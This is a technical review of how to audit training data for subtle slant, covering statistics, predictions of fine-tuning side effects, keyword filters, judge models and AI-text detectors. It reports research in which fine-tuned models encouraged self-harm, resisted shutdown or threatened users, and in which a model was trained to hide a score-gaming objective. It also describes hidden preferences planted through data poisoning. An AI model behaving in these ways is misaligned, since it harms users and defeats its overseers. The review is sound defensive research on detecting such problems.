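If 1% of documents are slanted, a sample of 300 will contain none of them about 5% of the time. Readers also overlook some of the slanted documents they see. If a reader recognises only half of them, the effective share is 0.5% and the chance of finding none rises to 22%. Bringing that chance back to 5% takes about 600 documents.

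A diffuse leaning needs a different calculation, because no single document is slanted enough to recognise. Suppose that scores on a readout follow a bell curve, and that the leaning raises every document's score by $d$ standard deviations. A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that a random slanted document scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Here

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

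where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d=0.05$ the AUC is 0.514, so sorting individual documents by this score would be barely better than tossing a coin.

Averages are much steadier than single scores. To detect the shift by comparing the averages of two groups, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

documents in each group. Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm when there is no shift, $1-\beta$ is the power (the chance of detecting a real one), and $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. With $d=0.05$, a 5% level and 80% power, $n=2(1.96+0.84)^2/0.05^2$, or about 6,300.

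If the auditor tests 1,000 candidate traits at the 5% level, a clean corpus will produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests. This raises $z_{\alpha/2}$ from 1.96 to 4.06 and the required sample to about 19,200 documents per group. Testing 1,000 traits instead of one takes only about three times as many documents, but the audit can find a leaning only if it is on the list.

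Using the same source texts in both groups can reduce the required sample far more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question on the same questions, because the differences vary less than the scores do. The same reasoning applies to two rewrites of one source text. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of source texts is $(1-\rho)$ times the number needed for unmatched groups. A correlation of 0.8 seems plausible for a readout that depends heavily on subject matter, and would reduce the number from 6,300 to about 1,260.

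The table gives documents per group for 80% power and an overall false alarm rate of 5%.

| Shift in standard deviations | AUC for one document | One trait | 1,000 traits, Bonferroni | One trait, matched sources ($\rho=0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.556 | 390 | 1,200 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.528 | 1,570 | 4,800 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 0.514 | 6,300 | 19,200 | 1,260 |
| 0.02 | 0.506 | 39,200 | 120,000 | 7,850 |

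Detecting a shift half as large requires a sample four times as large. An auditor with a fixed number of documents can solve the formula for the smallest shift the test could detect. This is worth doing before the audit starts, because the sample may be too small to detect any shift of interest.

### The theory behind the numbers

The gap between what one document and thousands of documents can reveal was at the centre of a dispute in 2023 about detecting AI-written text. Both sides used total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

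$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a document is equally likely to come from either source, no detector can identify the source with accuracy above $\tfrac12(1+\mathrm{TV})$.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a similar limit for the AUC of any detector:

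$$\text{AUC}\le \tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2.$$

The bound on a detector's AUC holds for any two distributions, including clean and slanted rewrites, although it was derived out of concern that detection would fail as model text came to resemble human text. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in a single-number readout corresponds to a total variation of about 0.02, so no detector that uses only that readout can have an AUC above 0.52. A better readout might detect more, because one number leaves out most of what is in a text.

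Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit looks much less discouraging when there are several samples from the same source. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the total variation between sets of $n$ independent samples approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If the total variation for one sample is $\delta$, the number needed to reach an AUC of $A$ is of the order of

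$$\frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-A}.$$

In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages instead of one. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise the AUC to only about 81%, so the way the researchers built the pairs may have contributed to the gain.

The $1/\delta^2$ rule is best used to estimate how many documents are needed to detect a diffuse leaning. If 1% of documents are overtly slanted and a clean corpus contains no such documents, $\delta$ is 0.01 and the rule gives 10,000 documents. A spot check needs only about 300, because one overtly slanted document is enough to show that the corpus isn't clean.

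Later writers have mostly treated the two results as compatible. Schnell points out that Sadasivan and colleagues studied what happens when two distributions move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues studied how much additional evidence helps to detect the difference that remains. Garland objects that both analyses assume known distributions, whereas the people who write clean text vary widely. If a fraction $\pi$ of them write in a way that is within total variation $\delta$ of what the detector looks for, then a detector with true positive rate $\beta$ has an average false positive rate of at least $\pi(\beta-\delta)$. In Garland's example, with $\pi=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.8$, this lower bound is 7.5%. A detector that judges one document at a time will keep flagging people who naturally write like a paranoid model.

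### What breaks the calculation

The figure of 19,200 documents is useful only if the leaning is one of the 1,000 candidates. If it could be any combination of 1,000 measurements, the search is much harder. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, analysed this problem for bell-shaped data. For weak shifts, their result implies a sample of roughly

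$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\sqrt{8D}}{\Psi^2}$$

per group, where $D$ is the number of measurements and $\Psi$ is the size of the shift along the best combination of them. With $D=1{,}000$ and $\Psi=0.05$, this comes to about 90,000 documents, even for the best possible test.

Many auditors would instead train a classifier to separate the two corpora and check whether it beats chance. In the same setting, a linear classifier needs about two and a half times as many documents as the best test, according to the formulas of Ramdas and colleagues. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) shows that the power of such a test depends on how far the classifier's accuracy exceeds 50% and on how many documents are held out for testing. Confirming an accuracy of 51%, for example, takes about 9,800 held-out documents per group, in addition to those used for training.

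A mismatched reference can produce a confident wrong answer. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined a detector of machine-written Russian and found that a text's source name alone separated human from machine text perfectly (median AUC 1.0). A model using 22 style features scored 0.997. No source had supplied both kinds of text, so the detector could succeed partly by learning how the researchers had assembled the corpus. For instance, all the texts that repeated whole sentences were human, mostly because of how the researchers had collected them.

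An auditor without the original texts might ask a model to write a reference corpus. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) does this for a related question, whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, and warns that the generated text can itself cause false positives. It proposes training one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the signal of interest, then counting only the second classifier's improvement over the first. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that this method failed on sets of 2,000 examples, where the text-only classifier already had an AUC above 0.78, the extra signal barely helped, and some verdicts were wrong. An auditor can still use the text-only classifier to check the reference corpus. If the classifier easily separates the suspect corpus from the reference even though the suspected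 leaning is subtle, the reference is probably a poor match.

Correlated documents make a sample look larger than it is. Gisler and colleagues, for example, had only 1,000 source sentences behind each set of 10,000 paraphrases. If scores for paraphrases of the same sentence have a correlation of $r$ and there are $m$ paraphrases of each, then $n$ documents carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

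independent ones. With $r=0.3$ and $m=10$, the 10,000 paraphrases would count as about 2,700. Miller gives a real case from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, as if there had been only about 1,000 independent questions. The remedy is to treat the source text as the unit when calculating uncertainty. Kaplan, for example, resampled whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

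An auditor can also mistake a rewriter's general style for a leaning. With tens of thousands of documents, almost any two rewriters will differ significantly on almost any readout. *You've Changed* (2025) reports that a test based on how predictable the documents were could distinguish mixtures of two models' text unless the mixtures differed by only 1%. Word counts and the proportion of words longer than six letters also reliably indicated a change in the underlying model. A readout meant to measure warmth could therefore rise just because one rewriter uses longer words. Matched rewrites by the same model remove much of this problem. Auditors can also run readouts for traits that nobody suspects. If these move as far as the readout for the suspected trait, style is the likelier explanation.

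## What people and language models notice when they read a dataset

The simplest way to audit a dataset is to read some of it and predict what a model trained on it will do. This is harder than spotting objectionable documents, because training can change behaviour that has no visible connection to the text. Researchers call a change a side effect when it falls outside the subject the data teaches.

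In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws, and the models began encouraging users to harm themselves and saying that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers surveyed experts before publishing and that the experts found the result highly unexpected. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, cited the survey when people on Twitter called the finding obvious, in an exchange that the blog post *on emergent misalignment* reproduces. Anyone who knew programming could have seen that the code was bad, but the experts didn't expect training on it to change the models' behaviour so broadly.

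### A test collection for readers

One survey about one result is weak evidence of how well people predict side effects in general. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger test from 6,575 small datasets of user requests and answers, most with about 150 examples. Training on any of them makes a model more likely to show one of eight target behaviours. Four are dangerous: encouraging self-harm, treating drink-driving as normal, threatening the user and resisting shutdown. The other four are answering like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed under criticism, recommending academic careers, and siding with an advanced alien civilisation against humanity.

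Ye and colleagues measured each dataset's effect by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, on it and then giving the model 75 to 96 prompts. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the target behaviour. They included a dataset in the collection if the average score was above the 95% interval for the model before fine-tuning and at least three answers scored above zero.

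One dataset starts with chatty advice about leftover chicken, missing cumin and how to teach a child to carry the one. After training on it, the model gave 27 answers out of 80 that at least hinted at approval of drink-driving, and its average score rose from 0.10 to 0.22. It told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine, "You can definitely drive home", then advised against driving for 24 hours in the same answer. In hindsight, the breezy reassurance in the cooking tips ("No problem at all!") looks like a clue, although all three models that read the dataset missed it. The contradictory advice suggests that some of these side effects come from a small model becoming muddled rather than from a settled attitude to drink-driving.

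Ye and colleagues looked for datasets that read like ordinary training data and have effects that are hard to predict. Readers would therefore probably have a higher success rate on a typical slanted dataset than on this collection.

Most of the side effects also appeared in other models. When Ye and colleagues trained five more models from two families, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. By contrast, the preference for owls in the number experiments mainly passed between copies of one base model. The side effects here therefore probably come largely from content or style that different models respond to in similar ways, and readers might be able to learn to recognise it. They are less likely to do so for the datasets that all three model readers got wrong, because only 53% of those affected all five models.

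### How well researchers and models predicted the effects

The human study used 64 of the datasets, eight for each behaviour. Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at doctoral level, and gave each one nine datasets. The screen showed ten examples from a dataset, and the reader could open the rest, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, the eight behaviours appeared in random order. Readers picked the one they thought the dataset would cause and rated their confidence.

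One dataset in each set of nine was an attention check that openly displayed either drink-driving or a nineteenth-century outlook. Ye and colleagues excluded the four researchers who chose the wrong behaviour for it, which left 21 people and 168 predictions. Excluding them was sensible for an experiment, but their errors matter for spot checks because 4 of 25 specialists missed a leaning that was explicit in the text. They may simply have been careless, as people doing routine checks often are.

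The remaining researchers named the target behaviour in 21% of their predictions, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many datasets cause more than one of the eight behaviours. If any behaviour the dataset causes is counted as correct, the researchers' score rises to 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. These margins of 8 and 13 percentage points have 95% intervals about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably learned something from reading, but it may have been very little.

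Ye and colleagues argue that lack of effort doesn't explain the result, since readers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and looked beyond the first ten examples in 35% of cases. The test reasonably approximates a spot check, but it doesn't show how well someone would do with an afternoon for each dataset.

The researchers were right more often when they felt surer, although they usually described their answers as educated guesses. An auditor organising a spot check should therefore ask for a confidence rating with each verdict and give little weight to the hesitant ones.

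The three model readers, GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol (in increasing order of price), did much better on the same 64 datasets. The table also includes a baseline that always answers "resists shutdown" without looking at the data.

| Reader | Named the target | Named any behaviour the dataset causes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | about 50% |
| Always "resists shutdown" | 12.5% | 67% |
| 21 researchers | 21% | 63% |
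| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra reasoning, three attempts | 57% | 86% |

The models had some advantage in this comparison because they always received the whole dataset and the full definitions of the behaviours, while the researchers started with ten examples and short descriptions. Even so, the gap is large enough that a model looks like the better choice for a first pass.

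Paying for a larger model didn't consistently improve results. Sol named the target most often on these 64 datasets, but across the whole collection a cheaper version beat it on some kinds of dataset. The money may be better spent on having a model read each dataset several times. When Ye and colleagues had Luna read each dataset eight times, with the options in a new order each time, the reliability of its score rose from 0.67 for one reading to 0.94 for the average of eight.

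All three model readers failed to name the target on 20% of the datasets in the whole collection. Three random guessers would all fail on about 67%, so the models clearly extract something from most datasets. People are unlikely to catch what all three models miss, because they struggled with the same datasets. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three models got right, but only 5 points above chance on those that all three got wrong.

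A real auditor has no list of eight options to choose from, so in a more realistic version of the task, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and proposed up to four side effects in its own words. A judge found a full match with the target for 19% of the datasets, a partial match for 37%, a weak match for 25% and no match for 19%. The judge could also see examples of the trained model's behaviour, which helped it recognise correct guesses that were worded differently from the target.

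### Why 57% becomes 86%

Ye and colleagues designed the human study to count only the target as correct. They then found that many datasets had other effects, so they trained two new models on each of the 64 datasets and tested all eight behaviours. Every dataset caused at least one behaviour besides its target. If any behaviour the dataset caused counts as correct, about four of the eight options are correct on average, so guessing scores 50%.

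The broader rule seems fairer to a reader who correctly predicts an unplanned effect. But a reader can also score well under it by predicting more resistance to shutdown for every dataset, because 67% of the study's datasets had that effect on the model. The imaginary reader in the table, who reads none of the datasets, scores higher than the researchers this way.

Sol benefited from this. With extra reasoning, it made 192 attempts (three for each dataset) and named the target in 110. Of the other 82, 64 answered "resists shutdown", and 44 of those counted as correct under the broader rule, as did 12 other misses. In total, 166 attempts (86%) counted as correct, but without the 44 shutdown answers the figure is 64%.

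Those 64 answers were right 69% of the time, about as often as the same answer would be for a randomly chosen dataset, so they are weak evidence that Sol had found anything in the text. The 57% is a better measure of what reading contributed, although it doesn't count good predictions of unplanned effects. The researchers' extra credit was spread over seven behaviours. Sol's lead doesn't depend on the scoring rule, since Sol scored 45 points above chance on targets alone and 37 points above under the broader rule.

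Oddly, many unrelated datasets make a model resist shutdown. Ye and colleagues suspect that Qwen originally answers questions about its own shutdown with stock disclaimers, and that fine-tuning makes it engage with the questions instead. They also found that training on ordinary data alone pushed some behaviours over their threshold. Gisler and colleagues saw a similar effect when training on neutral paraphrases increased their student model's preference for eagles.

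Ye and colleagues set a stricter standard for an extended collection with 18 behaviours, requiring a dataset's effect to exceed the average of 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary data by at least three standard deviations. They also rewrote the shutdown prompts. When they retrained models on 540 of these datasets, 71% still caused resistance to shutdown, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the effect. However, an auditor can expect it from almost any small dataset of this kind, so a reader who predicts it reveals little about the particular dataset under audit.

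The readers' failure rate on the same 540 datasets depends on the scoring rule. All three model readers failed to name the target for 44% of the datasets, but that figure falls to 28% if naming any behaviour that the dataset caused counts as a success. When Ye and colleagues trained again on the same data, only 66% of the datasets reproduced their target effect under the strict standard. The effects that failed to reproduce were mostly weak to begin with, so some of the readers' errors may concern effects that don't appear in every training run.

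### Forecasting whether anything will go wrong

The readers in these tests knew that every dataset had an effect. In an early experiment, Ye and colleagues offered the models "none of the above", but dropped the option because the models chose it too often. The study contains no clean datasets, so a false positive rate can't be calculated from it, yet an auditor usually needs to know first whether a dataset will have any harmful effect.

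To test this, Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, flattery and hiding uncertainty. Forecasters received a description of a model, a dataset and a failure, and estimated the probability that training would make the failure more common. Ten of the datasets contain subtle examples of one failure in one field, such as flattering business advice. Six contain only harmless questions and answers, and the rest are samples of real training data, most with a known share of bad examples mixed in.

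To measure each failure, Chen and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad option each, and every model answered each question 20 times. An increase counted only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on the harmless datasets. In the final test, which used datasets and stronger models that were not used to build the forecasters, 95 of 426 combinations (22%) showed an increase.

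Leading models did badly when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. Their AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so well on the datasets from Ye and colleagues, was right 48.8% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases. Matching a dataset to one of eight listed effects is apparently much easier than judging whether a particular model will change by more than its usual drift. Models were no better at forecasting the effects of their own training, with an AUC of 0.45.

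Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the work. A model agent with tools for sampling and searching a dataset of 1,000 examples looked for harmful patterns and wrote a short report, without knowing which failure was in question. A second reader used the report to score how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. A formula fitted to the results of earlier training runs then combined four numbers:

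$$P(\text{increase})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0+w_1r+w_2c+w_3b+w_4m)}}.$$

Here $r$ is how often this failure had increased in earlier runs, $c$ is the coherence score for this failure, $b$ is the highest coherence score for any failure, $m$ is how often the model showed the failure before training, and the $w$ values are fitted weights. The AUC rose to 0.80. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always forecasting 22%.

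The fitted formula relied almost entirely on $b$, the strongest push towards any failure. Datasets with a high $b$ also tended to cause more kinds of failure (correlation 0.79). This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that side effects occur together. It may be more realistic to ask a reader how strongly a dataset pushes towards bad behaviour in general than which behaviour will appear.

The fitting contributed little to the ranking. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the four numbers in its prompt, its AUC was 0.785, though its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the structured reading and the record of earlier runs.

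Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a sample of real conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, however, their difference from models trained on all the data was within the margin of error. A multiple-choice test may poorly predict how a model behaves in conversation, and the forecasts depend on the same kind of test.

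The forecasts also depend on visible evidence in the data. The failures in these datasets were subtle, but a careful reader could find them. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o look for hidden preferences in data that never mentioned the preferred thing, and it detected none. Training on one of their datasets raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as the favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Like the dolphin paraphrases, these examples had already been filtered, in this case by people and models screening for anything related to Reagan, so another reading of the same kind had little chance of success.

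### Searching instead of sampling

An auditor with the whole dataset can spot-check random documents and also search for more examples of anything suspicious. The best-known test of this is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and also trained it not to reveal this. Other teams, who knew nothing about the objective, then tried to find it. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and analysing the training data.

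*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This is good evidence that an auditor should insist on seeing the data, but weaker evidence about what reading alone can detect, because the teams could also test the trained model, and a strange answer from the model can suggest what to search for. Only one team lacked the data, and it may have differed from the others in other ways.

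The hidden objective in the game also had a definite subject, so someone who suspects that a model is gaming its scores can search the data for mentions of scoring. In the dataset of cooking tips, a search for "alcohol" or "driving" would have found nothing useful, and readers would have had to suspect the cheerful tone.

The forecasting experiment doesn't show how much searching adds, because Chen and colleagues didn't test the search tools separately. The agent could search all 1,000 examples but read only about 100 to 200 of them, while the forecasters that did badly saw 100. The agent also wrote a report and had help from past results.

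### Reading a rewrite beside its original

A reader auditing a rewrite can compare it with the source. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested how well models do this. It planted one change of meaning in each of 80 short passages, such as turning "often" into "always" or "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". One version left the rest of the passage as it was, while in another a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then compared each version with the original and decided whether it preserved the meaning.

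Rewording the text around a planted change made all four models more likely to wrongly approve the passage, raising their false approval rates by between 23 and 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the planted change was the only difference, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text was also reworded. In one case it noticed the change, called it a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and approved the passage anyway.

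A short checklist helped a great deal. When the models were told to check qualifications, frequency, scope and similar points, three of them approved at most one altered passage each, although Gemma 4 still approved 19 of 80. It is unclear how often the checklist leads models to reject acceptable passages. The only acceptable passages in the test were originals with a new heading, and one model rejected 8 of 77 of these. Models this strict might reject most faithful paraphrases, which Kaliutau didn't test. The rewording may also have altered more than the planted sentence, since 20 of 24 reviewed rewrites contained possible further changes.

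This adds to the doubts about how faithful the dolphin paraphrases were. But Gisler and colleagues used different judges and a numerical score, so one study's error rates don't apply to the other.

There is much less evidence about human readers. People have trouble telling even whether a model has paraphrased a text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2026) reports that people identified paraphrases by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with an average accuracy of 53%. The test did not measure whether they could detect behavioural leanings.

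In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had a model tone down ten opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC by replacing emotive words, so that an "attack" on a law became "criticism" of it. When 100 conservative raters saw both versions side by side, they rated bias against conservatives at 63.1 out of 100 in the originals and 59.4 in the softened versions. The difference was small but statistically reliable.

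In the main experiment, 176 Republicans saw only one version of each headline. The softer wording did not change how trustworthy or complete they found the headline, or how willing they were to consider its view. The group that compared the versions side by side answered different questions, which may also help explain the different results. In a second experiment, a heavier rewrite that changed the framing as well as the words raised conservative readers' trust.

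Feroz and Kunst also had six models simulate the 176 readers, matching their ages, politics and attitudes. With every model, the simulated readers reacted clearly to the softened words. An auditor who uses a model to estimate how much people would notice in a text could therefore get a figure that is far too high.

Headlines are very short, and these readers were judging trust and political bias, not predicting a model's behaviour. Studies with longer passages tend to be small. In a study from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), four people each read 20 paragraphs from research papers, for a total of 80 readings. GPT-6 Astra had rewritten each paragraph in two versions, and each person saw only one of them. They rated, among other things, how certain the authors seemed.

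No large study seems to have tested whether people can detect a subtle leaning in rewritten prose when they can compare it with the original but don't know what to look for. That leaves Krishnan's claim about the "paranoid" news items untested. A good test would mix slanted rewrites with neutral ones by the same model, so that readers couldn't score well by flagging everything. It would also need to be much larger than the existing studies. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from chance takes about 800 independent judgments, and a study with 80 could reliably detect only accuracies of about 66% or more.

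## Scoring documents one by one with filters, judges and classifiers

Software can score every document in a corpus, whereas a person can read only a few hundred. An auditor can use a keyword list, a language model acting as a judge, or a trained classifier. Each scores one document at a time, and the auditor flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Keyword lists take the least work to set up. A judge needs a careful written description of the leaning, and a classifier needs labelled examples, often thousands.

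### Keyword filters

A keyword filter counts how often the words on a list occur in a document and compares the count with a threshold, which is sometimes a single match. Filters work well for names, products and stock phrases, and they can process a whole corpus on ordinary computers.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) built such a list to remove text in which intelligent machines or other non-human beings come into conflict with humans. The researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of which had this theme, and added terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator" by hand. They aimed to match all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The finished list also caught essays on software, ecology and government.

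The researchers drew many of their examples from web pages that contained science-fiction terms, so a story about a hostile machine had little chance of entering the test if it used none of those terms. Even a perfect score on those 230 documents would therefore be weak evidence that such stories are detected. Labelling a random sample avoids this problem, but finding enough examples of a rare leaning then takes a great deal of reading.

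A keyword list can also decide which documents get a closer look. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing knowledge useful for biological weapons, sent only documents with two or more listed terms to a classifier. About 92% of the pre-training documents never reached the classifier, which helped limit its computation to an estimated 0.83% of that used for training. This approach makes sense for a subject that is hard to discuss without technical terms. But an overconfident summary of a knee study contains no telltale terms, so a keyword list would screen it out before a classifier could check it for overconfidence.

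### Judges with a written rubric

A judge model reads a document together with a rubric (a written description of what to look for) and returns a rating, usually with reasons. It can recognise a stated view however it is worded. "Sensible people take the train" and "I'd sooner walk to Marseille than fly" share no telltale word, but a judge could tell that both speakers dislike planes.

A stricter rubric can give a very different result. When Doan and colleagues checked whether their rewritten user messages kept the original request, a lenient judge approved 96.6%. Under a stricter check, with separate labels for added, dropped and altered content, only about three in four messages kept the exact request. Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things, so an auditor should publish the rubric with the result.

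Asking for evidence before the verdict also helps. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked models whether a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had written its prose. For texts with human ideas and AI prose, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy in judging the source of the ideas was over 10 percentage points higher when it first listed its observations with quotations.

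An auditor can check the quotations, but the stated reasons may not have produced the verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was too old to be a model's work because it contained an early date. When it made this argument about human texts that a model had reworded, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the prompt. The dates therefore don't seem to have caused the verdicts, even though the model cited them as a reason.

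The auditor can set a threshold by running the judge on clean documents and choosing a score that only, say, 1% of them exceed. Whole-number ratings from 0 to 10 may be too coarse, since 6% of clean documents might score 7 and none higher. Averaging the judge's ratings over several readings of each document gives a finer scale.

Judges are expensive to run on a whole corpus. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol, with documents averaging 751 words. At that rate, judging 500 million documents would cost about $13.5 million. It costs less to have the judge label a sample and train a classifier on those labels.

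### Trained classifiers

A classifier returns the probability that a document belongs to a class, such as "slanted". It may be a formula with a dozen measurements or a small language model adapted to the task, and it takes little compute to run once trained. It is good at recognising a distinctive style, including patterns that nobody could describe in a rubric, but it learns only from its labelled examples.

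When training a classifier, the clean examples matter as much as the slanted ones. For *Deep Ignorance*, experts labelled ordinary biology documents as well as dangerous ones, so that the classifier would not flag all biology as dangerous. For a classifier that detects a leaning, the clean examples would be neutral rewrites of the same source texts as the slanted ones.

Many developers choose the threshold that gives the highest $F_1$ score on labelled documents:

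$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of slanted documents flagged, $FP$ the number of clean ones flagged and $FN$ the number of slanted ones missed. The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In *DETER* (2026), where the goal was to remove medical text, this threshold would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of all tokens. *DETER* also cites earlier work in which a model quickly got better at an unwanted subject once even a few documents on it had passed the filter. If a small remainder can do harm, it is worth accepting more false alarms.

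Removing documents can affect a model even when they are chosen at random. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of ordinary conversations and measured how much its misbehaviour increased in simulated chats. The increase was 0.13 with all the data and 0.21 with a random half. An auditor testing whether a filter helped should therefore compare it with random removal of the same amount of data.

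Deliberate slanting is harder still to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that no filter they tested reliably stopped slanted data from influencing a model, even when the filter's designers knew exactly what to look for.

### Detecting machine-written and machine-edited text

Commercial detectors of AI text can help an auditor identify which documents a model has rewritten, but they don't test for slant.

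Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, runs a reference model over the text and computes

$$D(x)=\frac{\log p(x)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\log p(x)$ is the log-probability of the text's actual tokens, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation that would result if a model had picked the token at each position. Human writers make more unlikely choices, so their texts usually score lower. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related models. Other detectors, such as Pangram and ProseLens, are classifiers trained on labelled text. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a model to estimate how much AI editing a text has had, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method asks a model to rewrite the text and counts the changes, because models tend to alter their own kind of prose less than human prose.

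Detectors that do well on text a model wrote from scratch can do badly on human text a model has rewritten. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) had four small open models produce both kinds of text using 1,800 human source texts, and set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals. The table shows their results for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and results from Desai and colleagues for ProseLens and six leading chat models on a different collection.

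| Detector | Catches text written by a model | Catches human text reworded by a model | Flags human text by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 31% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 94% | 15% | 1% |
| ProseLens | 93% | 48% | 0% |
| Six leading chat models | 96–99% | 77–81% | 0–0.4% |

A detector built to detect AI editing can do better. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested one version of EditLens on human texts edited by three open models. It caught 91% of them with 5% false positives. The prompts asked for changes to between 30% and 70% of the text, so these were not especially light edits.

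For lighter edits, accuracy depends partly on what counts as AI text. In *IdeaLens* (2026), which pools 12 collections of human text that a model had polished or paraphrased, Pangram 4 labelled 43.8% of the documents human. Desai and colleagues explain that Pangram ignores editing below a certain amount, so some of these labels may be correct by its own standard. In one of their test collections, a model had changed a median of only 2% of the words in the texts counted as AI prose.

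False positive rates also vary widely between detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when machine text should have been rare, while an open detector flagged 1,593. An auditor of rewritten text would want to use the "mixed" label that many detectors have, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found much higher false positive rates for Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT when "mixed" counted as AI use.

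People who often use chatbots for writing can be very good at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, showed five such people 300 articles, half of them written by models. The majority vote was wrong about one article. On a first batch of 60, four people with little experience of using chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled 52% of the human ones as AI. They were nearly as confident as the experienced readers. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists several studies in which specialists also did poorly, including one where 63 university lecturers recognised only 57% of AI texts.

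Even the five experienced readers varied in accuracy. One caught none of the 30 articles that a model had written and disguised as human work. The test also used 2024 models that wrote complete articles, so it doesn't show whether such readers would notice an existing page that a model had lightly rewritten.

### Style changes that anyone can count

An auditor with many documents can also look for rewriting by language models by counting stylistic features. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories while preserving their meaning. All three models moved 13 measures of style in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31%, commas rose by 67% and dashes more than quadrupled. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller, but most were still in the same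 direction.

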